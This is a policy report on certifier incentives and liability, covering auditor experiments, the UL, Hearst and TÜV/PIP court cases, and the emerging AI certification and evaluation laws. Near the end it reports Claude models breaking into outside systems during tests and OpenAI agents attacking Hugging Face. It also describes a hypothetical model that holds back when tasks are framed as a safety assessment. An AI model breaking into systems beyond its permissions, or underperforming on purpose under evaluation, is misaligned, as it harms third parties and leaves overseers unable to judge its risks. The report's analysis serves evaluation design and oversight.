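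Rotating auditors seems to help a little. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported 4% fewer violations when at least one team member had audited the factory before. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may look in the same places as last time. But Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation cannot do much if the client picks every new auditor. Rotation also has a drawback in fields where auditors need time to understand a client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments there should last longer than a year.

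The make-up of the audit team had effects of about the same size. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken, so about four courses would offset the effect of having the supplier pay. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference. Teams with more experienced auditors reported more violations, though each extra year added less. All-male teams reported the fewest violations, and mixed teams reported nearly half a violation more. Better training is among the easiest reforms because it doesn't require changing the contracts, but it will not help if auditors have a reason not to report the violations they find.

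The factory audits offer little support for surprise visits, which European regulators made compulsory for medical devices after the PIP fraud. Unannounced visits found only about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, and the difference could have been chance. One reason may be that many of the violations, such as too few emergency exits, are harder to hide at short notice than PIP's containers of gel. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, yet reporting still improved when someone else might later repeat the readings.

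Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on a product certifier such as UL. Testing appliances requires expensive equipment and specialised staff, so only two or three laboratories may be able to take a given job, and random assignment would then do less to separate a laboratory from its regular clients. Someone would also have to set the fee for pooled payment. If it is too low, the tests will be poor, as they were in Gujarat, and if it is high regardless of quality, makers will pay more without getting better tests. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor, so there was also little existing practice to learn from.

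All of these studies measured problems that somebody had already defined, such as too much soot, a locked exit, a faulty exhaust system or, in the bond studies, default. The remedies might make certifiers much more honest about known hazards without helping them identify new ones. Paying for accuracy could even discourage auditors from looking for other hazards. An auditor in Gujarat earned more by matching the colleges' readings of the listed pollutants, and would have earned nothing for finding a poisonous chemical that neither had to measure. A scheme could offer a separate reward for reporting new hazards, but someone would have to judge which reports deserved it, and none of these studies tested such a reward.

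## Court rulings on when certifiers are liable

Another way to discipline a certifier is to let the people it failed to protect sue it. The studies comparing payment arrangements did not cover this option. An injured buyer usually has no contract with the certifier, so a court must decide both whether the certifier owed the buyer a duty of care and whether it was careless.

### When an outsider can sue

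American courts once generally required privity, a direct contractual link between the parties, even in suits against manufacturers. That changed after a 1916 case in which a Buick's wheel, made of defective wood, collapsed and injured the car's owner. New York's highest court held Buick responsible even though the owner had bought the car from a dealer, and nearly every other state came to accept the principle. But a certifier neither makes nor sells the product. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware found no earlier ruling on whether a testing company owed care to people with whom it had no contract.

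The court turned to section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law that judges may follow but need not. It covers anyone who agrees to perform a service for somebody else, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If careless work then leads to physical harm, the provider is liable when any one of three further conditions holds. Suppose a laboratory carelessly passes a weak brace on a stepladder, and the brace breaks under a buyer:

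- **Increased risk.** The carelessness made the injury more likely, because the maker would have strengthened the brace if the laboratory had failed it.
- **A duty taken over.** The maker owed its buyers a proper check of the brace, and the laboratory had agreed to do that job.
- **Reliance.** The maker or the buyer trusted the laboratory's result and so did not check the brace.

To be liable under section 324A, a defendant must first have undertaken the particular task that it allegedly did badly. In *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), the California Supreme Court treated this requirement as the foundation of the rule. A laboratory that agreed only to test a ladder's braces would not be liable under that section for lead in the ladder's paint.

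### An exploding fire extinguisher

In January 1963 Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when a co-worker's extinguisher exploded and injured him. The label carried UL's name, the word "Inspected", and a statement that the extinguisher had passed a test at 500 pounds of pressure. Hempstead sued the manufacturer and UL.

UL asked for judgment without a trial because it had no legal relationship, or privity, with Hempstead. Virginia had abolished the privity requirement in 1962 for suits against manufacturers and sellers, and UL argued that the legislature must have meant to keep it for suits against anyone else. UL also said that it only tested products against its standards and did not approve designs. The judge called this "straining at words", since UL would not list a product whose construction it considered unsafe. The county's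 fire code also let an official accept an extinguisher as suitable because UL or another recognised laboratory had listed it, and this helped the manufacturer sell the extinguisher to the apartment complex.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware predicted that a Virginia court would apply section 324A, and reasoned that a careless approval had increased the risk compared with a careful one. This comparison favors victims, because careless testing is nearly always riskier than careful testing. A stricter court might have compared the careless approval with no UL testing at all. Hempstead would then have had to show that UL's approval helped put the extinguisher in the building, which the fire code might have allowed him to do.

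The ruling only sent the claim to trial. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that UL had been negligent, which UL denied. UL blamed the manufacturer for joining the steel body badly to its bronze collar, a manufacturing fault rather than a design fault. A later California opinion said that the court had found UL liable, but at the time of the ruling nobody had proved that UL did anything wrong.

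### The Good Housekeeping seal

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal considered a claim by a woman who had slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor in shoes she bought that day. The shoes carried the seal of Good Housekeeping, a magazine that told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". The woman alleged that its publisher, Hearst, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

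The court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that somebody reasonably relies on. Hearst had endorsed the shoes for profit to persuade people to buy them, so it owed those people ordinary care in awarding the seal. The judges acknowledged that they gave more weight to public policy than to whether the claim fitted a traditional legal category.

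Hearst argued that "good" was only an opinion. The court replied that Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested expert, so it could be liable for a careless opinion too. The seal's promise of a replacement or refund also did not limit what an injured buyer could claim.

However, the court refused to hold Hearst liable without proof of negligence. At most, the seal implied that Hearst had examined samples and found the design and materials satisfactory. A manufacturer might have to pay for a single badly made pair of shoes even if it had taken care, but an endorser who had never seen that pair should not. This part of the ruling fits Rawie's point that certification does not prove anyone tested a particular unit.

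Hanberry's claim still had to go to trial, where Hearst could argue that everyone knows new soles are slippery. Almost twenty years later, in *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called the Hanberry ruling the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine. This kind of claim requires a physical injury. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a buyer who therefore could not bring one over an allegedly false certificate that chickens had been humanely raised.

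### Hazards outside the certifier's task

Raymond Dekens repaired small appliances for more than 35 years. Some contained asbestos, and he died in 1999 with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), the California Court of Appeal considered his family's argument that when UL certified such appliances as safe, it had also undertaken to protect him from asbestos.

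UL presented evidence that it tested small appliances for fire, electrical hazards and accidents such as cuts from sharp edges, but had never tested them for medical risks from asbestos or told anyone that they were free of such risks. The family pointed out that UL's standards allowed asbestos insulation in some microwave ovens, and that its website described its work as testing for "public safety". The court held that neither fact showed UL had undertaken to protect people from cancer. UL therefore won without a trial, and the court did not need to consider increased risk or reliance.

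The family also relied on UL's 1979 testimony to Congress about asbestos in hair dryers, in which one representative said that a full UL listing meant UL had investigated "all foreseeable hazards". Read alone, that phrase could cover asbestos, which had already prompted a congressional hearing. But UL had also testified that it had no medical expertise of its own and used a disclaimer for hazards beyond its abilities, such as toxicity. The court accepted this narrower account of what a listing covered.

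UL could have acted without becoming an expert on cancer. It told Congress that a standard test for asbestos release seemed feasible, but that it could not determine the health risk from the result. It therefore proposed to prohibit asbestos that might escape from a dryer, since manufacturers could make dryers without it. A design rule like this can sometimes remove a hazard that a certifier cannot measure.

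The ruling gives a certifier a reason not to test for such hazards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test for asbestos release would cost $20,000 and bring in $30,000 more in fees, but the certifier would have a 1% chance of doing it carelessly and owing $5 million. Its expected liability would be $50,000, so adding the test would lose it $40,000 on average, even if the test prevented $1 million of harm. If it left asbestos outside the scope, it would avoid both the cost of the test and most of the liability.

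This protection applies to hazards outside the task, but a certifier may have continuing duties within it. In Dekens, the court contrasted UL with a plumbing association that listed a plastic pipe and then learned that the manufacturer was not meeting its standard. The association removed the pipe from its list 14 months after the first warning and eight months after tests had confirmed the problem, and only because the manufacturer had not paid its inspection fees. Meanwhile, a builder installed the pipe in an apartment complex, where it deteriorated. An appeal court let the claim against the association proceed because it had undertaken to inspect manufacturers and delist those that did not comply.

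The pipe case suggests that a certifier must act when told that a product fails the standard, for example because a ladder's brace is too thin. If the report is instead that customers have found a new use for the product, such as bolting winches to the ladder's top step, the certifier can reply that it never undertook to assess that use.

The date of the test can also protect a tester. In *Artiglio*, women sued Dow Chemical over its research on silicones, done mostly in the 1940s and 1950s and partly for Dow Corning, a company it half owned. Dow Corning began trials of silicone breast implants in 1962. The California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical owed the women no duty because any harm to them was too remote when it did the research.

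Justice Mosk dissented, arguing that Dow Chemical could have foreseen harm to people with silicone implants, even if it had not thought of breast implants. He based this on earlier silicone implants. Doctors had reported an artificial urethra in 1950, and a device for draining fluid from the brain became widely known in 1955.

The disagreement comes from how broadly judges describe the use. Few people would foresee a furniture winch on a stepladder, but many would foresee the same use if it were described as hanging a heavy load from the top. If the description is broad enough, almost any use counts as foreseeable.

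UL's legal position may also have weakened since 2003. The California Court of Appeal distinguished the Good Housekeeping case partly because there was no evidence that UL licensed its mark for its own economic gain. UL was a nonprofit then, but a listed company now does its certification, which would make the same argument harder.

### The duty to be alert in Europe

UL could choose which hazards to test for, but European law set the main tasks of TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that certified PIP's breast implants. After French inspectors exposed PIP's use of industrial silicone, the courts had to decide how thoroughly TÜV should have checked for it.

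Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany on 1 December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sought €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the wrong silicone by checking delivery notes and invoices. The lower German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that certification served to get PIP's products onto the market and was not meant to protect patients. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical device rules required.

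In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. The rules allowed all three, and several parties argued that each was therefore optional. The court accepted that notified bodies needed some discretion, but held that they had a duty to be alert and, when evidence suggested that a device might not comply, to take all necessary steps.

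The court also held that the purpose of the notified body's work was to protect patients, so certification did not serve only the manufacturer. But each country's law determined whether a patient could claim damages from a careless notified body. National courts could not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones, or make them impossible in practice.

This duty may not cover a new misuse. It arises when a device may not comply with the rules, which required devices to be safe when people used them for their intended purpose. A report of harm from another use may be important without suggesting a breach.

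### German and French rulings on PIP

Schmitt's case returned to Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, which ruled against her in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017). TÜV's last visit before her operation had been in March 2006. The court accepted the finding that TÜV had no reason to investigate PIP more closely before December 2008. Schmitt cited an American warning from 2001, but it concerned implants filled with salt water, and TÜV learned of it only in 2011.

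She also argued that the risk of fraud was obvious, because a manufacturer could easily switch silicones without anyone noticing. The court replied that such a general danger did not require special checks, even for the riskiest devices. She had given the lower courts a French report on PIP but had not explained what it showed, so the high court would not consider her new argument that PIP had needed special monitoring since 2002.

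In 2020 a health insurer seeking €50,287 for follow-up operations on 26 women had more success. In *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof rejected the claim that TÜV's contract with PIP also protected patients. Nobody had shown that the women chose their implants because of TÜV's work, which patients could not see. But the court held that the laws on certifying devices were meant to protect patients, so a notified body that carelessly broke them could owe patients damages.

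The judges were concerned that if only the manufacturer could sue, a certifier would risk paying damages for being too strict but not for being too lenient. Testers have been sued over their treatment of new products. In a Massachusetts case reported by Leagle, patent holders sued the testing organisation Factory Mutual over a plastic fire extinguisher that they could not successfully market without approval from a recognised tester.

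The German high court sent the case back to Nuremberg because the lower court had never examined the insurer's allegation that TÜV had failed to act on irregularities going back to 1996. The high court did not find that TÜV had been careless.

French courts went further, after several reversals. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV and a related company liable to distributors and patients, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). The court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 1,700 women while experts assessed their injuries, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, the newspaper reported. The Paris appeal court held TÜV partly liable in 2021 but rejected many of the claims. TÜV objected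 that the Paris judgment contradicted the EU ruling and a January 2021 decision by the appeal court in Versailles, according to the newspaper.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed to exercise proper control and vigilance, a ruling that Le Quotidien du Médecin described as settling TÜV's responsibility. A lower court had held that TÜV did not need to consider surprise visits until September 2006. The Cour de cassation (2023) found that an unannounced visit was justified earlier, because auditors had access to accounts showing that PIP bought too little of the approved gel to make its implants, and none at all in 2004.

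In another ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) also limited how far back TÜV's responsibility could go. It rejected a decision that blamed TÜV for PIP's use of the CE mark from April 2001. The lower court had itself found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed the discrepancies in the accounts at its November 2004 audit.

The French and German courts reached different results under the same duty to be alert. In Germany, Schmitt argued that TÜV should have examined PIP's invoices, but the court held that TÜV needed a reason to do so. In France, the court found that reason in PIP's accounts. The German approach could reward auditors for not examining a manufacturer's accounts, since an auditor who never sees a discrepancy has no reason to investigate. The French approach avoids this problem only if the auditor had access to the accounts.

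French courts continued this approach in January and June 2024, when they held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise or specially prompted inspections (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). In Germany, the 2020 ruling made it possible for patients to claim, but they would still have to prove that the notified body breached its duties and that the breach caused their injury.

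For newer devices, the 2017 regulation makes surprise audits compulsory, so a notified body that skips them can no longer rely on the Schmitt ruling. In 2026, however, *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband, warned that a European Commission reform would largely abolish surprise audits. Later that year TÜV-Verband criticised the European Parliament's health committee over the same reform, warning that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The association's members have a financial interest in audits. But if surprise audits became optional again, injured patients might again have to show what evidence should have prompted one.

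### The effects of liability on certifiers

The PIP case illustrates why victims want a second party to sue. PIP was insolvent, and its insurance covered only harm that occurred in France. Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz* that the EU's Court of Justice let this limit stand in 2020. The reinsurer Gen Re thought that many victims had turned to the notified body partly because PIP had too little insurance.

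A certifier may also be unable to pay for such a disaster. If each of the roughly 400,000 women with PIP implants received the €3,000 that the Toulon court awarded provisionally, the bill would be €1.2 billion. EU rules required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, except in some cases where the state took responsibility. But the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this requirement did not by itself give patients a right to compensation, so patients in some countries could have no claim against a notified body even if it was fully insured.

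Potential bills of this size would probably raise fees. Suppose, with invented figures, that carelessness by the certifier causes one €1.2 billion disaster for every 10,000 certificates. The expected cost is €120,000 per certificate, which an insurer would want to recover through premiums. Small certifiers might leave the market, and makers of rarely used devices might struggle to find a certifier. Liability could also make certifiers more careful. If a €5,000 check of gel purchases halved the chance of disaster, it would save €60,000 in expected damages, but a certifier that patients could not sue would have much less reason to pay for it.

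Certifiers can also try to protect themselves through wording, with mixed results in court. Good Housekeeping's promise of a refund did not limit claims for injury. UL's evidence about what it had tested defeated the asbestos claim, even though buyers could learn nothing about asbestos from an ordinary UL mark. A certifier therefore gains more from defining its task narrowly than from trying to cap what it will pay. A law that sets the minimum task, as the European device rules do, limits how narrowly the certifier can define it.

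There seems to be no good evidence on how large any of these effects are. Justice Mosk wrote in 1998 that a court should see an empirical comparison of costs and benefits before limiting the liability of people who test medical materials, and that none appeared to exist. UL stayed in business long after *Hempstead* despite the possibility of being sued, but that is little evidence of how smaller certifiers would fare. UL's toxicity disclaimers are also weak evidence that liability narrows what certifiers cover, because UL attributed them to its lack of medical expertise.

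To learn whether a major ruling led certifiers to test more carefully or merely to promise less, researchers could count the hazards and uses covered by certificates issued before and after it, then compare the results with those for similar products the ruling did not affect. This is more promising than comparing French and German notified bodies after 2023, which would not settle the question because these bodies certify devices for the whole EU and can face claims in either country.

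## What AI evaluation and certification have shown so far

AI certification is too new to have a record like those for hair dryers or drugs. The main certificates are about three years old at most, and many of the new laws on AI assessment are not yet fully in effect. More evidence exists about how testing works in practice, because developers have let outsiders examine their models for several years, and several tests went badly wrong in 2026.

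### Certificates for products, organisations and agents

UL now certifies products that contain AI against UL 3115, an "outline of investigation", the kind of document UL writes when no full standard covers a product. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* describes the assessment as a check that a product has safety measures appropriate to its intended use and level of risk. The requirements cover robustness, data handling, transparency, documentation and human oversight.

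If UL certifies a talking teddy bear built on a general-purpose model, the certificate applies to the bear as a toy and not to the same model in a tutoring app. It also may not cover misuse, such as a teenager coaxing the bear into explaining how to pick a lock. UL Solutions leaves responsibility for the product's design and operation with the maker. UL defeated the asbestos claim in *Dekens* partly because the task it had taken on was similarly narrow.

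UL Solutions also sells training and advice on AI safety. Where ISO/IEC 17065 applies, the company must not advise a maker whose product it certifies.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, roles and procedures. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing models before release, but the certificate does not cover the models themselves. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors.

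In January 2025 the assessment firm Schellman certified Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to ISO/IEC 42001. The next year Claude models broke into outside systems during badly configured tests. A customer who had taken the certificate as an assurance about Claude's behaviour would have misread it. The break-ins do not prove that the audit was careless, since a firm with sound procedures can still make mistakes.

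AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that act for a user, for example by issuing refunds or editing code. Assessors repeat its technical tests every quarter, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article by the head of the firm that certified Anthropic. The main American accountants' institute and AIUC, the start-up behind the standard, now offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, an older examination of how a company protects data.

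AIUC also links its certificate to insurance, which gives an insurer the same reason to want strict tests as UL's first backers had. Claims could reveal unforeseen uses, because a customer who has lost money has a reason to report how it happened. But an insurer can exclude a use from the policy, just as a certifier can leave it out of the certificate's scope.

Quarterly retesting is frequent by the standards of other industries, but AI products change quickly. If the supplier of the model inside an agent updates it every six weeks, the agent will run on eight or nine versions a year. Quarterly tests can cover at most four of them, and a yearly audit can cover one. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the maker to report changes that may affect compliance, but a company that rents its model may not know what the supplier has changed.

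None of these schemes certifies a general-purpose model itself. Researchers have compared organisations certified to ISO 9001 and OHSAS 18001 with similar uncertified ones, but there seems to be no such study yet of certified AI products or organisations. Nobody can therefore say whether certified products are safer, or whether certification makes products safer.

### What the new American laws require

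Several American states have passed laws on independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI systems. The California entries in this table follow the text of the two laws. The others follow a comparison, current to October 2026, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). "Frontier" developers build the most capable general-purpose models, and "none reported" means that the comparison lists no immunity or benefit in court.

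| Law or bill | Status | Who must undergo assessment | Who assesses | Risks | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | IVOs that the state designates | Risks of an AI system or model, with no fixed list | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | From 2029, only registered auditors | Whatever the relevant state law covers | None stated |
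| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody (voluntary pilot) | Up to five IVOs that the state approves | Set by the state | Verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | "Competent" and "financially independent" auditors | Catastrophic | None reported |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers, twice a year | IVOs with a federal licence | Catastrophic | IVOs immune from suit except for wilful misconduct |
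| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | IVOs with a federal licence | Catastrophic | None reported |

Of the enacted laws in the table, only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an outside assessment, and its first audits are due in 2028. It also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model, so the yearly audit is not the law's only way of keeping up with changes.

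Two other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence and let each IVO choose which risks to assess, much like the American certifiers that Rawie found writing their own standards.

### California's two laws

The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. It sets no date for the first designation, although some press accounts describe the 2028 date as a deadline for certifying the IVOs themselves.

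An independent verification organization (IVO) may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This bars a developer from paying directly for a favorable result, but the developer can still choose its verifier and drop one that is too strict, as clients could in Gujarat and New York.

Every designated IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods and on any change in its funding that affects its independence. The law does not require the report to include how many systems the IVO assessed or how many failed. Without those figures, the state will find it hard to notice an IVO that passes every system.

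SB 813 also makes an audit relevant in a lawsuit over harm from AI if the audit was done under a standard "identified" through the law. It does not require the audit to have covered the use that caused the harm. A developer could therefore cite a cybersecurity audit of its model after the model gave somebody dangerous medical advice, although a judge could give that audit very little weight.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, objected in a letter to the bill's sponsor that the law does not explain who identifies the standards or how. It warned that companies might feel they had to buy audits to protect themselves in court, even though audits are supposed to be voluntary. It also pointed out that applicants need no minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. The group's members would prefer lighter duties, but this last complaint would be fair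 to raise about any certifier. OpenAI, listed in the letter as a member, supported both California laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

From 2029, the second law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state before they sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it resembles an audit of a management system more than a test of a product. To register, an auditor describes its services and procedures. The state publishes that description with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor, so registration does not amount to accreditation.

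The law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to report anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, along with any material gaps in its evidence or access. UL's pass marks don't give buyers this information. However, the audit report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

AB 1405 bars auditors from judging their own work and from seeking a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final version lets an auditor start negotiating with the client as soon as the audit ends, so the hope of a well-paid job could still affect the findings. The law also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct to the state, which would have helped a junior technician at Industrial Bio-Test.

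### Verifiers' immunity and catastrophic risk

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the federal discussion draft, would give verifiers the strongest protection. It would make an IVO immune from liability for everything except wilful misconduct. That would rule out claims like the one against TÜV Rheinland, which patients accused of carelessness rather than deliberate wrongdoing. More firms might then be willing to assess AI, and they could charge less. But a careless firm would stand to lose only its reputation and perhaps its licence.

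The Illinois law and both federal bills concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A law with a threshold like that would have done little about hair dryers, which killed people one at a time. Starting with catastrophes is defensible because frontier models might do harm on a much larger scale than hair dryers could. But schools and hospitals will learn little from these audits about how a model fails in everyday use.

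Connecticut's pilot is broader, because the state can choose which harms the standards cover. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, describes it as a voluntary system in which experts assess products against the state's safety standards. According to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a policy institute must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. If the institute collects data on both participating and non-participating companies, this could become the first useful comparison.

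### The White House accord and federal testing

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use.
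2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal force. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start".

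Desai notes that the accord does not say who may do the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could have its controls judged by the firm that designed them and still say it had kept its promise. California's AB 1405 will forbid this in the audits it covers, but the accord applies to assessments that no state law requires. Desai's firm would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the accord does leave these points open.

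The federal government also tests models itself. In May 2026 several leading developers agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to frontier models before release, according to the consultancy EY. An executive order of 2 June made this kind of voluntary review official policy. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, which the signed order cut to 30 after industry objected.

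A government tester does not depend on a developer's fee, so it has one less reason to be lenient. But the developers take part voluntarily and could withdraw if they disliked the results. The method was also secret, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework for the reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy may keep developers from training their models to pass, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding faults in the tests, the way Jesse Aronstein found faults in UL's tests of wire connectors.

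### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse much as Guide 51 does, but adds that misuse can result from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems" as well as from human behaviour. If a shopping agent tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing an account balance, the supplier cannot dismiss the case merely because no person misused the chatbot.

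The duty to assess foreseeable misuse applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Each has an intended purpose, so an assessor can ask how people might depart from it. The Act puts general-purpose models under separate rules. Their developers must keep technical documentation. Kalkar and colleagues point out that they must also give information to companies that build the models into their own systems. The teddy bear's maker would be entitled to learn about the model's capabilities and limits, though the developer can protect its trade secrets.

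Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Unlike a breast implant, the model does not need certification from a notified body, but the European Commission may evaluate it and appoint independent experts to do so. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. These rules at least allow someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, which was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat.

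### Who has chosen, paid and admitted the evaluators

Developers have mostly set the terms of outside evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, report that outsiders usually get access when a developer invites or hires them. Some developers have limited what evaluators could learn about a model or its effects, and others have allowed very little time.

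Short deadlines weaken the evidence because they leave time for fewer tests. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, and 4,000 put it at 0.075%. If one evaluator had a week and another had four, and both report no failures, a reader who doesn't know how long each had could easily give the two reports equal weight.

Publicly funded auditors have had trouble with access too. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to supply it in a credible, complete and timely form. A hospital or school that uses a general-purpose model will often be in the same position, with its supplier controlling much of what an auditor needs.

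In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Stan reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI supplied free, and that METR ran a model from the same family as the one in the attack.

OpenAI's credits paid for much of METR's investigation into the company, and OpenAI could have withdrawn its support. However, METR could not spend the credits on anything else, and there is no evidence that they changed its conclusions. A small nonprofit might not have managed the inquiry without them. METR also used a related model, which might share the blind spots of the model under investigation. Cash from a foundation would remove only the financial problem. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would be a better check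 for shared blind spots.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" access. Anthropic then arranged for the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. This could solve the access problem, since evaluators might see training records and internal warnings that an outsider would never know to ask for. It could also make evaluators more reluctant to offend the companies hosting them. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over what the evaluators may publish have already begun.

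Evaluators are also a small group. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found evaluators have close social and professional ties to developers' staff and similar ideas about which risks matter. Even honest evaluators may therefore overlook the same uses that the developers overlooked, and changing how they are paid would do little to prevent this.

A developer's statement that outsiders tested its model is weak evidence by itself. Its value depends largely on who chose the evaluators, which version they tested, how long they had, and whether they could publish a bad result without the developer's permission.

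### Answers that change between tries

Evaluators need reliable tests even when they have full access to an AI system. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build, and people find it hard to predict how others will use or misuse an AI system in different settings.

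Certifying a model is difficult partly because it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose a certifier gives a model 1,000 easy questions. The model always gets 900 of them right, and gets each of the other 100 right four times out of five.

In a single run, the model would get about 20 of the 1,000 questions wrong and score 98%. If the certifier asked every question many times and counted only those the model always got right, the score would fall to 90%. A single run would therefore miss about 80 of the 100 questions that the model cannot reliably answer.

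Laboratories seldom face this problem with a stepladder. If a brace holds a load on Monday, it will almost certainly hold the same load on Tuesday. Suppose instead that a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question on 10% of tries. A tester who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer, the tester must ask n times, where

1 − 0.9ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

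which gives n = 29. A test with 1,000 questions would then need 29,000 answers. Software can run and grade many of them, so this is often affordable, but a short deadline or a limit on access could prevent it.

A certificate should state how many times the tester asked each question and whether the score counts every correct answer or only the questions that the model always got right, because a percentage alone shows neither. An average can also hide where the failures occur. A model that reads text well but misreads pictures may be fine for drafting letters and dangerous for checking X-rays.

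### Work that depends on how the task looks

A model's score might also depend on how the tester describes the tasks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model completes 30% of a set of coding tasks when the tester calls them ordinary product work, but only 20% of the same tasks when the tester calls them a safety assessment. The safety assessment would then understate what the model can do.

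This would matter most for tests in which a low score is reassuring. Before releasing a model, a developer may want evidence that it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. If the model does badly, it may lack the ability or it may have held back, and the score alone does not show which.

An evaluator can describe the same task in several ways and compare the scores. A large gap would reveal a problem, but a small one would be only partly reassuring, because the evaluator might not have thought of a description that would have changed the score.

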